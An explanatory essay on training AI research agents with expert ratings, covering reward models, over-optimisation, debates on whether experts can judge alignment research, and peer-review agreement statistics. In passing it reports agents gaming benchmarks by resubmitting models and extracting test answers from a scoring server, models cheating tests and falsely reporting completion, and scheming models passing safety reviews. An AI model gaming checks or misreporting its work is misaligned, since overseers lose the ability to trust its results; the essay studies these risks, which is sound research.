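# Expert human ratings as reward for AI-produced alignment research

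## How expert ratings become a training signal for AI researchers

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and on finding out whether they do. It includes experiments on existing models, theory about future ones, and the assessments a company relies on when deciding whether a model is safe to release. AI systems now do a growing part of this work. Computers can score some of it, but for much of the rest nobody has a test that separates good research from research that merely looks good, so developers rely on experts' judgment.

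An expert rating is a score, a ranking or a choice between two outputs that comes from an expert. Developers can use these ratings to evaluate a model or to train it. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, each output receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make outputs with high rewards more likely. Experts can supply rewards directly, but a training run produces far more outputs than they could read, so in practice developers train a second model to imitate their ratings and do most of the scoring.

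### What AI systems produce

Research proposals are the clearest case. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for safety experiments and asked experienced researchers to judge them. One prompt concerned an AI system that attacks the monitoring around it at points the designers never tested. The model proposed testing whether a system that can observe side effects of the monitoring, such as delays, attacks it more successfully than one that knows only the written specification. A researcher rating this proposal has to decide whether the question matters, whether the experiment would answer it, and whether anyone would act on the answer.

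AI systems also run experiments. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents work in parallel on the open problem of training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. The agents proposed methods, tested them and shared their findings over five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

Experts can grade whole papers too, at least in the wider field of AI research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two papers that agents wrote on questions human researchers had already published on. Those researchers then graded the agents' papers. The agents managed all of the research engineering and dropped marketable claims when the evidence went against them, but they presented their work poorly. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and one had no figures in its main text,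 while the corresponding human paper had 15. Pages and figures are easy to count, but someone has to read a paper to judge whether its conclusions follow from its experiments.

Safety assessments are the most consequential product of this research. The assessment Anthropic published in June 2026 contains an automated audit of the model's behaviour and Claude's review of the alignment assessment. The conclusions of such documents still rest on judgment, including about what particular incidents imply. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low" rather than "very low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

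### Work that a benchmark can score

AI systems can already do useful alignment research without expert ratings if there is a good benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten failures that public benchmarks measure, including deception, sycophancy (caving to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel to reduce it in a small open model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and sent the trained model to a separate evaluator. Each agent repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

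The evaluator first worked out, for each benchmark, how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before the agents' training, and the optimum is 1. A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half of the gap. The agents' target was the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks (for three benchmarks, the cube root of their product). A method that closes 0.9 of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score 0.6 under an ordinary average but zero under the geometric mean, so an agent had to improve the model on every benchmark. The evaluator also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

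According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also beat the original model on a separate benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly held under Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI system invents conversations to provoke the failure and a judge model scores the worst behaviour.

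Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. For all seven failures the researchers worked on, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, the agents' methods closed an average of 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the ideas of six researchers, though the best human idea did much better than that average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts.

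Even a benchmark needs safeguards. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly resubmissions of an unchanged model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. Instruction-following fell for all ten failures, by roughly 10 to 12 points for half of them, and the capability check missed this because its samples were too small to distinguish such a drop from chance. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, agents recovered 97% of the performance normally lost to weak supervision, compared with 23% for the best earlier method that two of the researchers had tuned by hand, but some agents went further than resubmitting models and found out how to extract test answers from the scoring server.

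Wen and colleagues call this sort of problem "outcome-gradable" and say that most alignment research is not. Chen and colleagues likewise caution that their results "may not generalize to open-ended, hard-to-supervise research".

### Work that no benchmark can score

The share of the field outside that boundary depends on what counts as alignment work. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes empirical research, conceptual research and direct alignment work. Empirical research involves designing and running experiments towards a given aim, while conceptual research involves working out what the aim should be, how to reach it and how to measure it. Direct alignment work is the engineering that makes a particular system more aligned, such as auditing its training data. Cotton-Barratt expects empirical research to be automated largely without special effort,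 since it needs much the same skills as any other AI research. Conceptual research is harder to automate because it offers no verifiable signal of progress.

Cotton-Barratt counts benchmark design as conceptual work, which awkwardly blurs the boundary. Before admitting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its items and 25 model responses by hand to judge whether it elicited the behaviour in question. The automatic score thus depended on a judgment that could not be checked automatically. Wen and colleagues likewise conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

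*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a 2026 paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. On a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, people can verify success and experts agree about it. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, people can recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to specify what makes it a bus. A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy task on which human judgment is systematically wrong, not just noisy.

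Their main example is the step from experiment to conclusion. Researchers cannot release a possibly dangerous model to see whether it does harm, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and then judge how much the results say about the system they care about. Combining results is also difficult. Ten papers that each suggest a model is safe may provide little more evidence than one if they all rest on the same doubtful assumption.

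The distinction between noisy and systematically wrong judgment matters a great deal for ratings, and a simple model shows why:

rating = true worth + shared error + private error

If the private errors of different experts are independent and typically one point in size, averaging the ratings of four experts reduces the typical private error to half a point, and averaging sixteen reduces it to a quarter of a point. In general, this error shrinks with the square root of the number of raters. Averaging does not reduce the error that experts share. The model also depends on each proposal having a true worth on which the ratings could converge, but on some questions alignment researchers disagree about what would make work valuable.

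### From a proposal to a reward

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, built a working version of the rating pipeline for alignment research. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 about 360 research proposals from training programmes for alignment researchers and had it write a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment on each. To keep the study affordable, they used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, in place of the human expert. The same steps apply when people do the rating. The following case and its numbers are invented.

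A team asks its model for research on how to detect when language models lie. The model proposes building a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activity of the model being studied and flags lies. It then proposes training the studied model to evade the probe and measuring how accurate the probe remains. The team puts this proposal into a batch of 300 for experts to rate.

Three alignment researchers score the proposal from 1 to 5. To give the scores a fixed point of comparison, the team uses the scale of Baig and colleagues, on which 1 is typical language-model output and 5 is comparable to a proposal from a full-time safety researcher. Two of the researchers give it a 4. The third, who thinks probes will fail on the systems that matter, gives it a 1, which brings the average to 3.

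The average already contains error. If the other two raters had shared the third expert's views, it might have been 1.5, so the choice of raters moved the result by more than a point. There is also ordinary noise, since one of the 4s came from a researcher who skimmed the method section and would have given a 3 on another day. All three raters also missed that the names of the proposal's test files reveal to the model that it is being tested. Bowkis and colleagues give this example, a file called scheming_test.py, of a mistake that an AI agent might make and a human researcher probably would not. Reviewers who do not expect the mistake may not look for it, in which case their ratings all contain the same error.

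The team cannot rate every output this way. Baig and colleagues gave their raters 90 minutes for fifteen proposals, or six minutes each. Ye and Benton used on the order of 100,000 scores when they trained directly on their expert's ratings. At six minutes each, 100,000 scores would take 10,000 hours, even with only one rating per output.

The team trains a reward model, which predicts expert ratings and can score far more outputs than experts could read. It learns from the 300 rated proposals and the experts' comments. For the probe proposal it predicts 3.4, which is 0.4 above the experts' average. The experts tended to favour proposals with a concrete list of deliverables, and the reward model gives too much weight to the list in this one. It also cannot learn that the file names are a problem, because no expert ever marked a proposal down for them.

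The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes four proposals in answer to the same question, and the reward model scores them 3.4, 3.1, 2.9 and 2.6, an average of 3.0. Ye and Benton used group relative policy optimisation, an algorithm that compares each output's score with those of its group. The probe proposal scored 0.4 above the average, so training makes text like it more likely and text like the weakest proposal less likely. If the reward model scores every proposal too high by the same amount, the excess cancels out in the comparison and doesn't affect training. But if it overvalues lists of deliverables, every training step pushes the model towards writing such lists.

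Every hundred steps the team has experts rate some of the new proposals:

| Training step (invented data) | Reward model's average score | Experts' average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| 200 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| 300 | 4.5 | 3.2 |

For the first 200 steps, the reward model's score and the experts' own rating of the proposals both rise. After that, the score keeps rising while the experts' rating falls, which is known as over-optimisation. The model has learned to write proposals that promise six deliverables and leave out every doubt. Ye and Benton saw the same pattern when they trained against a weak reward model. It appeared within a few hundred steps, at a point that varied from run to run.

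The team returns to the model's step-200 checkpoint and asks the experts to rate a new batch of proposals. The old ratings would not work because they describe proposals from before the model picked up its new habits. The team updates the reward model with the new ratings and resumes training. In one version of their procedure, Ye and Benton used 100 expert ratings for a check after every 50 steps, because they found over-optimisation difficult to reverse.

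Such checks compare the reward model with the experts, so they cannot detect the experts' own mistakes. If the experts' average had kept rising to 4.2 at step 300 because the model had become better at writing proposals whose flaws they overlook, the training run would have looked successful in the table. Bowkis and colleagues expect optimisation to concentrate the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Ye and Benton's experiment could not have revealed this problem, because it treats the expert model's score as the truth.

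## The argument over whether expert approval tracks correct research

Alignment researchers have argued since at least 2022, mostly without data, about whether experts reliably prefer correct research. One side reasons from how well people judge other kinds of work, and the other from the effects of training an AI with a judge it can fool.

### Why judging research might be easier than producing it

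In *Alignment MVP* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment: an AI system just capable and aligned enough to speed up research on aligning its successors. It would not need to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many ideas at once. Leike thought people could supervise it because "evaluation is often easier than generation". Researchers can often recognise good ideas they could not have come up with themselves, so a lab could ask a model for a million ideas and keep the best. If people can recognise good alignment proposals, perhaps with help from AI, existing methods of training on human ratings might be enough to build such a system.

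Leike gave the fullest defence of the claim that evaluating work is easier than producing it in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). For many problems in computer science, checking a solution seems to take far less work than finding one. Spectators can follow games they could not play well, and buyers can compare smartphones they could not build. A NeurIPS paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and twelve to review, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. In the 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike extended the claim to academic research in general, including alignment research.

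The NeurIPS figure is weaker support than it looks, because two committees that overlook the same flaw also agree. A game ends with a winner, and a smartphone's owner can see whether the battery lasts the day, but research often lacks such a check. Leike also gave examples where evaluation is hard. Buyers of nutritional supplements, for instance, cannot test them without a laboratory, and poor products often flood that market. Evaluation may also become much harder when the work is designed to deceive. A person who controls only the randomness in a training run can plant a backdoor in the resulting model, and a reviewer who doesn't know the trick will approve the code.

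Leike also argued that if experts cannot tell good alignment proposals from bad ones, human research is stuck too, since a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else. In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), the discussion of Leike's post on the forum LessWrong, critics replied that people rely on more than the text when they judge a colleague's proposal. They usually have reason to think that the colleague was trying to be right, and the colleague can inspect the reasoning behind the proposal. Human proposals contain honest mistakes, but nobody has selected those mistakes for their ability to survive review.

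The same discussion included a more ambitious argument against expert approval, based on counting. Suppose that 2^200 possible proposals look promising to a reviewer and that 2^100 of those are correct. A proposal drawn at random from the promising ones is then almost certainly wrong, and selecting harder for proposals that look promising does not help. Another commenter objected that the argument would apply equally to human proposals, and that it gives nearly the same answer however good the reviewer is. The objection seems right, since neither people nor language models draw their proposals at random.

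The two sides came closer to agreeing about the length of reviews. The commenter who rejected the counting argument agreed that fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work when the review is short, but expected this to reverse quickly as reviews get longer and informed critics point out flaws. This is a difficulty for using expert ratings as reward, because such ratings have to be quick; Baig and colleagues' raters had about six minutes for each proposal.

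If people never accepted a bad proposal, training on their ratings would be enough, but Leike thought people were unlikely to be that reliable. Leike put more hope in the weaker claim that people with AI assistance are better at judging proposals than at producing them.

### The case against expert approval

Bowkis and colleagues give the most developed argument on the other side. They imagine a company that uses each generation of AI agents, alongside human researchers, to work out how to align the next. Each round ends with an estimate of the probability that the next model is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. They assume the agents doing the research are not scheming, and ask how the estimate could still be badly wrong.

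Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers have no direct measure of success and must rely on proxies. A team that wants a more capable model, by contrast, can train one, run a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Chen and colleagues describe their own benchmarks as only proxies for misalignment in deployment. In a LessWrong reply to Bowkis and colleagues, a specialist in testing physical AI systems argued that part of the problem is more tractable than they suggest, because testers can record which relevant situations a system has been through and search for the ones they missed. The specialist conceded that covering these situations does not show whether a proxy has anything to do with alignment.

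The next premise is that experts misjudge these proxies systematically. Bowkis and colleagues support it mainly with the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, without evidence that it existed. This example shows that a whole field can share an error for a long time, but not how often alignment researchers do so or on which questions. The argument depends most on this premise, which also has the least direct evidence of any.

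If experts do have blind spots, training on their approval will tend to produce the kinds of errors they miss. Suppose a batch of AI-written papers contains 50 coding mistakes, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 50 unjustified conclusions, of which they catch 10%. Review removes half of the errors, but 45 of the 50 that remain are unjustified conclusions, and a second review with the same detection rates would catch only nine of those 50. The papers are better, but a clean review is now much weaker evidence that a paper is sound. Review only removes errors, whereas training on the reviewers' ratings may teach a model to write more unjustified conclusions if they make its papers more impressive.

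Bowkis and colleagues cite signs of this pressure in current models. On coding tasks with no honest solution, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. But evaluators could easily recognise these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible. The figures are evidence that models produce false successes, but they don't show that experts would miss them in research.

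Reviewers may also miss errors because they are unlike the ones people make, such as the test file whose name gives the test away. Bowkis and colleagues add that models can pick up subtle clues about who wrote a text, so a test might reveal its origin in a way no human reviewer would think to check. Some of these errors should become easier to catch with experience. Once somebody has noticed the file name, a short script can look for it in every later experiment. This would not help if solutions for very advanced systems depend on concepts people cannot follow at all, a possibility Bowkis and colleagues also raise. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, by then at Anthropic, expects this problem to come later. He expects that people should be able to read and understand the work of an AI that does research at a human level, and that such an AI could then take on the harder problem.

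The last premise is that errors in AI research are correlated. Copies of one model share weights and training data, models trained on the same reward model inherit its biases, and human reviewers have biases in common. A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. A company thinks its next model is equally likely to be scheming or safe. Ten papers then report favourable results. Each paper was certain to be favourable if the model was safe and had a 50% chance of being favourable if it was scheming. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But the papers might all rest on one theory of how models behave. If that theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a wrong theory would produce favourable results whatever the model is like, the probability of scheming is about 9%. It would stay at about 9% even after a hundred more favourable papers based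 on the same theory.

A reply to Bowkis and colleagues compares this to the pricing of mortgage-backed securities before 2008. Analysts estimated how closely defaults would be correlated using data from a period in which house prices had only risen. Each calculation made sense on that basis, and better aggregation would not have helped, because nobody involved had an incentive to question that basis. A comment under Leike's 2026 essay argues that science is protected from error because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, and that a field relying on one family of models loses much of that protection.

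Bowkis and colleagues conclude that developers cannot simply train on human feedback for these tasks, and they see two alternatives. One is to train on easier tasks and rely on the skill generalising. Leike had warned that relying mainly on such generalisation is "flying blind". The other is to break a judgment into parts that people can check, possibly with AI systems debating each other. But some of the parts will still require judgment, and existing methods cannot reliably recombine parts whose errors are correlated.

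### Whether later results would correct the mistakes

Physics also relied on fallible judgment, and physicists did eventually give up the aether, after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues accept that science usually corrects itself, but less reliably in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. They doubt that alignment research can count on this. If an assessment clears a dangerous model, the company may discover the mistake only by deploying the model, and may not get a second attempt. Mistakes in most other work are easier to recover from. For example, one commenter on a related essay noted that a company that hires a bad head of marketing will eventually notice that it has no new customers.

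How far experts' errors can be corrected depends on what they are judging. If they overrate a proposed experiment, someone wastes some time and computing power running it and learns little. Leike's optimism rests on iteration, in which researchers use an imperfect measure until models learn to exploit it, then replace it. Leike reports that successive Claude models became much better aligned on Anthropic's automated audits during 2025, but calls this alignment "on easy mode" because people can still understand what the models do. Bowkis and colleagues agree that researchers can test their methods on today's models, but doubt that the results will hold for models beyond human level. Their argument therefore applies fully to the judgment that a much stronger model is safe, but much less to the proposals and small experiments that experts would mostly be rating.

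Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) divides research similarly, by how people can evaluate it. Some research aims to raise a number on a benchmark. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, such as biology, people evaluate work through experiments and sometimes proofs. In conceptual research, neither helps much, so people can only think and argue about the work. The term is narrower here than in Cotton-Barratt's essay. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith's term excludes it because physicists could test its predictions.

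Carlsmith thinks that much of alignment research is normal science, and that people have a good record of judging it. Companies will also want to automate biology and physics, which gives them a commercial reason to solve many of the same evaluation problems. Carlsmith worries more about conceptual alignment research, such as identifying threats or assembling a safety case, because it resembles philosophy and futurism, where disagreements persist. Carlsmith would therefore automate the empirical work first and use it to find better ways of judging the conceptual work. For example, researchers could train a model only on the easiest physics problems and test it on harder ones that they can still grade. The results would be evidence about how the model would do on problems too hard for them to grade. One commenter replied that a model could instead learn to produce whatever looks right to people,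 in which case it would do well on the problems people can grade and fail on the ones they can't.

Carlsmith also distinguishes judging a piece of research from judging the process that produced it. Readers who know that a colleague works carefully and honestly can accept a paper without checking every step. They have less evidence about how an AI system works, so they must rely more on the paper itself. An expert who spends a few minutes rating an unfamiliar model's proposal must rely almost entirely on the proposal.

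Even normal science contains mistakes that experiments alone do not reveal. Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay had looked up how long certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, take to be reabsorbed, and found one published figure of about one millisecond and another of about ten. Repeating either experiment would have confirmed its result, but the commenter believed that one of them did not measure reabsorption. Carlsmith replied that once somebody suggests this explanation, further experiments can test it. The commenter accepted that people can usually check a claim that something is missing from an analysis, but pointed out that they cannot check a claim that nothing is missing. Expert ratings have the same weakness, because an expert who finds no flaw in a proposal gives it a high score whether it has no flaw or the expert missed one.

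### Independent noise and shared bias

Whether expert approval tracks correct research depends partly on whether experts make different mistakes or the same ones. In an invented example, proposal A is worth 3 points and proposal B is worth 2, but every expert overlooks a flaw in B, which raises all of B's ratings by 1.5 points. Each expert's ratings also contain errors, typically of one point, that are normally distributed and independent of other experts' errors. The table gives the chance that A has the higher average rating.

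| Number of raters | Typical private error in the average | A ranked first if experts see B's flaw | A ranked first if all experts miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 76% | 36% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 92% | 24% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 99.8% | 8% |
| 64 | 0.125 | over 99.9% | 0.2% |

Adding raters soon makes the right choice nearly certain if the experts see the flaw, but makes the wrong choice nearly certain if they all miss it. A single rater sometimes prefers A by luck, and averaging removes that luck. The private error shrinks in the same way in both cases, so a team could not tell which case it was in from the stability of its averages alone.

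If experts were noisy but unbiased, their ratings would be usable, though expensive. The top-rated proposals would be somewhat overrated. If true worth and each expert's private error vary by the same amount, a proposal that one expert rates two points above average is on average only one point better, or 1.6 points better if two points is the average rating from four experts. Highly rated proposals would still tend to be better, so training would push in the right direction. Most of what Bowkis and colleagues say about errors in individual papers would no longer apply, but their point about combining papers that share an assumption would still hold.

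Private disagreement can also reflect differences in taste rather than noise. In *TIGER* (2026), two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 research ideas, and three language models also served as raters. The study trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores. Each model predicted its own rater's preferences better than the other four models did. Two people are a small sample, but the result suggests that raters have stable tastes. Averaging their ratings gives the typical taste of the pool, which changes when the pool does and need not be correct.

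Another reply to Bowkis and colleagues is that AI-written research will contain hidden errors, but that these will do less harm because people who know the research is unreliable will give it less weight. A company might then learn no more from millions of AI-written papers than from thousands of human ones, and the main harm would be wasted effort rather than false confidence. This reply is partly convincing for people reading a safety assessment, if they discount the research by roughly the right amount. But discounting does not help in training that compares outputs with one another, because a uniform discount cancels out.

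Reasoning alone cannot establish how large the experts' shared errors are, how often they favour bad research, or whether a model will learn to exploit them during training before anyone notices. Researchers can estimate how much individual experts disagree by giving several of them the same work, but detecting errors the experts share requires an answer from another source. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two kinds of test. In one, non-experts judge work that experts find easy, and the experts' verdict is treated as the correct answer. This can show whether a method helps weaker judges, but it cannot measure the experts' own bias. The other uses finished research projects whose results are too recent for the model to have seen. Experts who also don't know the results could rate the project plans, and comparing their ratings with the results would show which judgments were wrong. This would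 work for empirical projects but not for conceptual research, which, as Carlsmith defines it, has no results to compare the ratings with.

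## Repeated-review experiments and agreement statistics

Researchers can measure how much experts disagree by giving the same work to separate groups of reviewers. NeurIPS, whose committees Leike cited to support the view that research is easy to evaluate, has done this twice on a large scale. The results show how consistently researchers in a neighbouring field judge complete papers by human authors when they have weeks to read them. They are therefore only a rough guide to how far experts agree about AI-written alignment proposals.

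### Two committees for the same paper

Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as chairs of the 2014 conference and revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They picked about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two independent committees. They divided the reviewers between the committees at random, but divided the area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, by hand so that each committee had the necessary expertise. Each committee assigned at least three reviewers to a paper, and authors replied to the two sets of reviews separately. The experiment produced two decisions on each of 166 papers.

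| Outcome | Papers in 2014 | Expected if each committee accepted a random quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Both committees accept | 22 | 10.4 |
| Only one committee accepts | 43 | 62.2 |
| Both committees reject | 101 | 93.4 |

The two committees disagreed about 26% of the papers, compared with about 37.5% if they had chosen at random. Yet about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had relied on the other committee. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, with only 22 in common. The overall agreement rate is higher than this overlap because it also counts the 101 papers that both rejected. With random choices, the overlap would have been about a quarter of each list. The figure of one half is imprecise because each list was short. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that between 38% and 64% of accepted papers would have been accepted again in a rerun.

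The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment after submissions had grown more than fivefold. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 882 duplicated papers. This time the organisers split the reviewers separately for each paper and did not tell the committees that a second copy existed. The committees both accepted 99 papers and disagreed on another 203, a disagreement rate of 23.0%, compared with 35.1% for random choices. Of the papers one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. The review process was about as inconsistent as in 2014, and the larger sample makes the result more trustworthy.

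Leike's figure of 77% agreement comes from this experiment, but it is less impressive given that random committees with the same acceptance rate would have agreed on 65% of papers. It also counts as agreement 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Huang (2026) excludes these papers in *The Review Lottery* and finds that the committees disagreed on 26.6% of the rest. The disagreement looks less serious, however, because the area chairs had marked many decisions as close. Counting near misses as agreement lowers the disagreement rate from 23% to 16%. Some authors also replied only to the more favourable set of reviews, which could have increased disagreement, but the effect was probably small because only two of the 50 papers with one-sided replies were accepted.

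The committees agreed much less about which papers were outstanding. NeurIPS selects a small number of accepted papers for talks. One committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers and the other chose 25, but only three papers were chosen by both, compared with about one expected by chance. The committees disagreed 35% less often than chance about ordinary acceptance, but only 8% less often about talks. The 35% figure would have been the same if they had accepted about a third of papers instead of a quarter. Choosing talks may be more subjective, because the organisers also consider whether a paper will interest a broad audience. Even so, the result suggests that ratings may be unreliable for finding a model's few best outputs.

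After the conference, the organisers showed area chairs the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two had split. In 48% of the responses, the chairs said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. They stood by their own committee's decision in 45% and thought the other committee had been right in only 7%. Some splits had more worrying causes, such as only one committee noticing an incorrect proof or closely related earlier work.

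### Quality, leniency and opinion

Cortes and Lawrence used a simple model to work out where the disagreement comes from. It divides each score into three parts:

score = quality + leniency + opinion

Quality is the part of a score that all reviewers of a paper share. Leniency is a reviewer's tendency to score every paper high or low, and opinion is the remainder, which is specific to one reviewer's view of one paper. Cortes and Lawrence fitted the model to about 6,000 scores on a ten-point scale. They estimated the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of each part as 1.28 for quality, 0.24 for leniency and 1.27 for opinion. Once leniency is removed, quality accounts for 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or 50%, of the variance, so they concluded that half of the variation in scores was subjective.

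Without the correction for leniency, the share for quality would be 46%, so differences in leniency explain only a little of the disagreement. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) found an even smaller effect in grant reviews, where removing all differences in leniency would reduce disagreement by about 1.5%.

The model's "quality" component is only what the reviewers' scores have in common, so if every reviewer overrates papers with impressive mathematics, that shared error counts as quality. The "opinion" component includes lasting differences in taste, misreadings and the effects of a bad day. Cortes and Lawrence could not separate these because each reviewer scored a paper only once. This matters for training because a reward model can learn a rater's lasting taste, as the raters in *TIGER* showed, but not the effects of a bad day.

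People who know the papers extremely well also disagree about them, so lack of time does not fully explain disagreement. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, asked NeurIPS 2021 authors to rank their own submissions by scientific contribution. When two co-authors ranked the same pair of joint papers, they disagreed about a third of the time. Authors also disagreed with the conference about a third of the time when it had accepted one of their papers and rejected another. Random rankings would disagree half the time. The survey does not prove that there is no right answer, because two papers by the same people may be closer in quality than two random papers, and co-authors may favour the one they worked on more. But it suggests that much of the disagreement would remain if raters had more time.

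Despite their knowledge, the authors also overestimated their chances of acceptance. The survey told them that NeurIPS had recently accepted about 21% of submissions, but their median estimate for their own papers was 70%. The actual acceptance rate was 25.8%.

Reviewers also disagree because they notice different things. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to divide the reviews of 298 papers from the 2021 experiment into individual claims and match claims that made the same point. A paper typically had seven or eight reviewers, who each raised about five issues. Together they raised 27 distinct issues, 81% of which came from only one reviewer. Only about a third of one committee's claims matched a claim from the other committee.

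Three or four reviewers found a little over half of the issues that all of a paper's reviewers found together. Liu and colleagues estimate how many more issues further reviewers of the same kind would have raised, and conclude that one reviewer raises only about 6% of the estimated total. A team therefore has a reason to use several raters even if it doesn't care about the precision of the average. The estimated total still leaves out flaws that reviewers of this kind would never notice, which are the ones Bowkis and colleagues worry about most.

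### Agreement in journals and grant review

Studies of peer review mostly summarise agreement with one of two statistics. For scores, researchers use the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which measures inter-rater reliability:

ICC = variation between works / (variation between works + variation among ratings of the same work)

An ICC of 1 means reviewers always give a work the same score while different works get different scores. An ICC of 0 means two scores for the same work are no more alike than scores for two different works.

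For decisions such as accept or reject, researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the 2014 experiment, the committees agreed on 74.1% of papers. Chance agreement was 62.5%, so kappa was 0.116 / 0.375, or about 0.31. In 2021, kappa was about 0.35 for acceptance and 0.08 for the choice of talks.

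*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average reliability of a single review, measured as an intraclass correlation (ICC), was 0.34, so about a third of the variation in scores came from differences between manuscripts. The average kappa was 0.17. Agreement was no better in the natural sciences than in the social sciences, and hiding the authors' names made no clear difference. Reviewers agreed about as well on short abstracts as on full papers, which is mildly encouraging for ratings of short proposals, although a six-minute rating differs from a review in other ways.

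The true average may be lower than 0.34. Larger studies tended to report less agreement, and Bornmann and colleagues think small studies that found low agreement often went unpublished. When they assumed that every study measured the same underlying reliability, which gives large studies more weight, the estimate fell to 0.23. The studies differed too much for this assumption to be realistic, but the drop shows how much the estimate depends on the small studies.

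*Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* compares Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic, with an alternative version and argues that Cohen's kappa makes reviewers look less reliable than they are. When most manuscripts get the same verdict, chance agreement is high, and even a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply. This argument is partly valid for accept-or-reject decisions, but it does not explain the low ICCs, which do not depend on how often reviewers reach each verdict.

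Results for grant applications are closer to what we would expect for research proposals, because reviewers judge work that nobody has done yet. Hesselberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, and the averages of three to five reviews that the funders used had reliabilities between 0.50 and 0.65. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites earlier values of 0.19 to 0.23 for single reviews, along with an unusual 0.80 from a study that modelled more of the review process.

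Hesselberg and colleagues found that specialists in an application's topic disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted before analysing the data. The specialists may have received the most complicated applications, or they may have seen more of the issues on which informed people differ. Reviewers responsible for examining an application in depth disagreed about 6% less. Neither effect is large, but together they make it doubtful that a team can get consistent ratings simply by recruiting more specialised reviewers.

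Agreement may be higher if a few experts read everything in their area. Bornmann and colleagues describe a trial of this system in which the average of about four readers' ratings had a reliability of 0.88. That figure is for ratings of the applicants, though, and it may be easier to agree about a person's record than about a plan.

Recent studies of machine-learning conferences are consistent with the older literature. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) uses reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, in computer science and other fields. When a review of one paper gave a higher score than a review of another, other reviews of the same two papers ranked them in the same order 61% of the time, while chance would give 50%. The two papers' scores generally came from different people, so differences in leniency lowered the figure. Raters who each compare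 both papers directly should agree somewhat more often.

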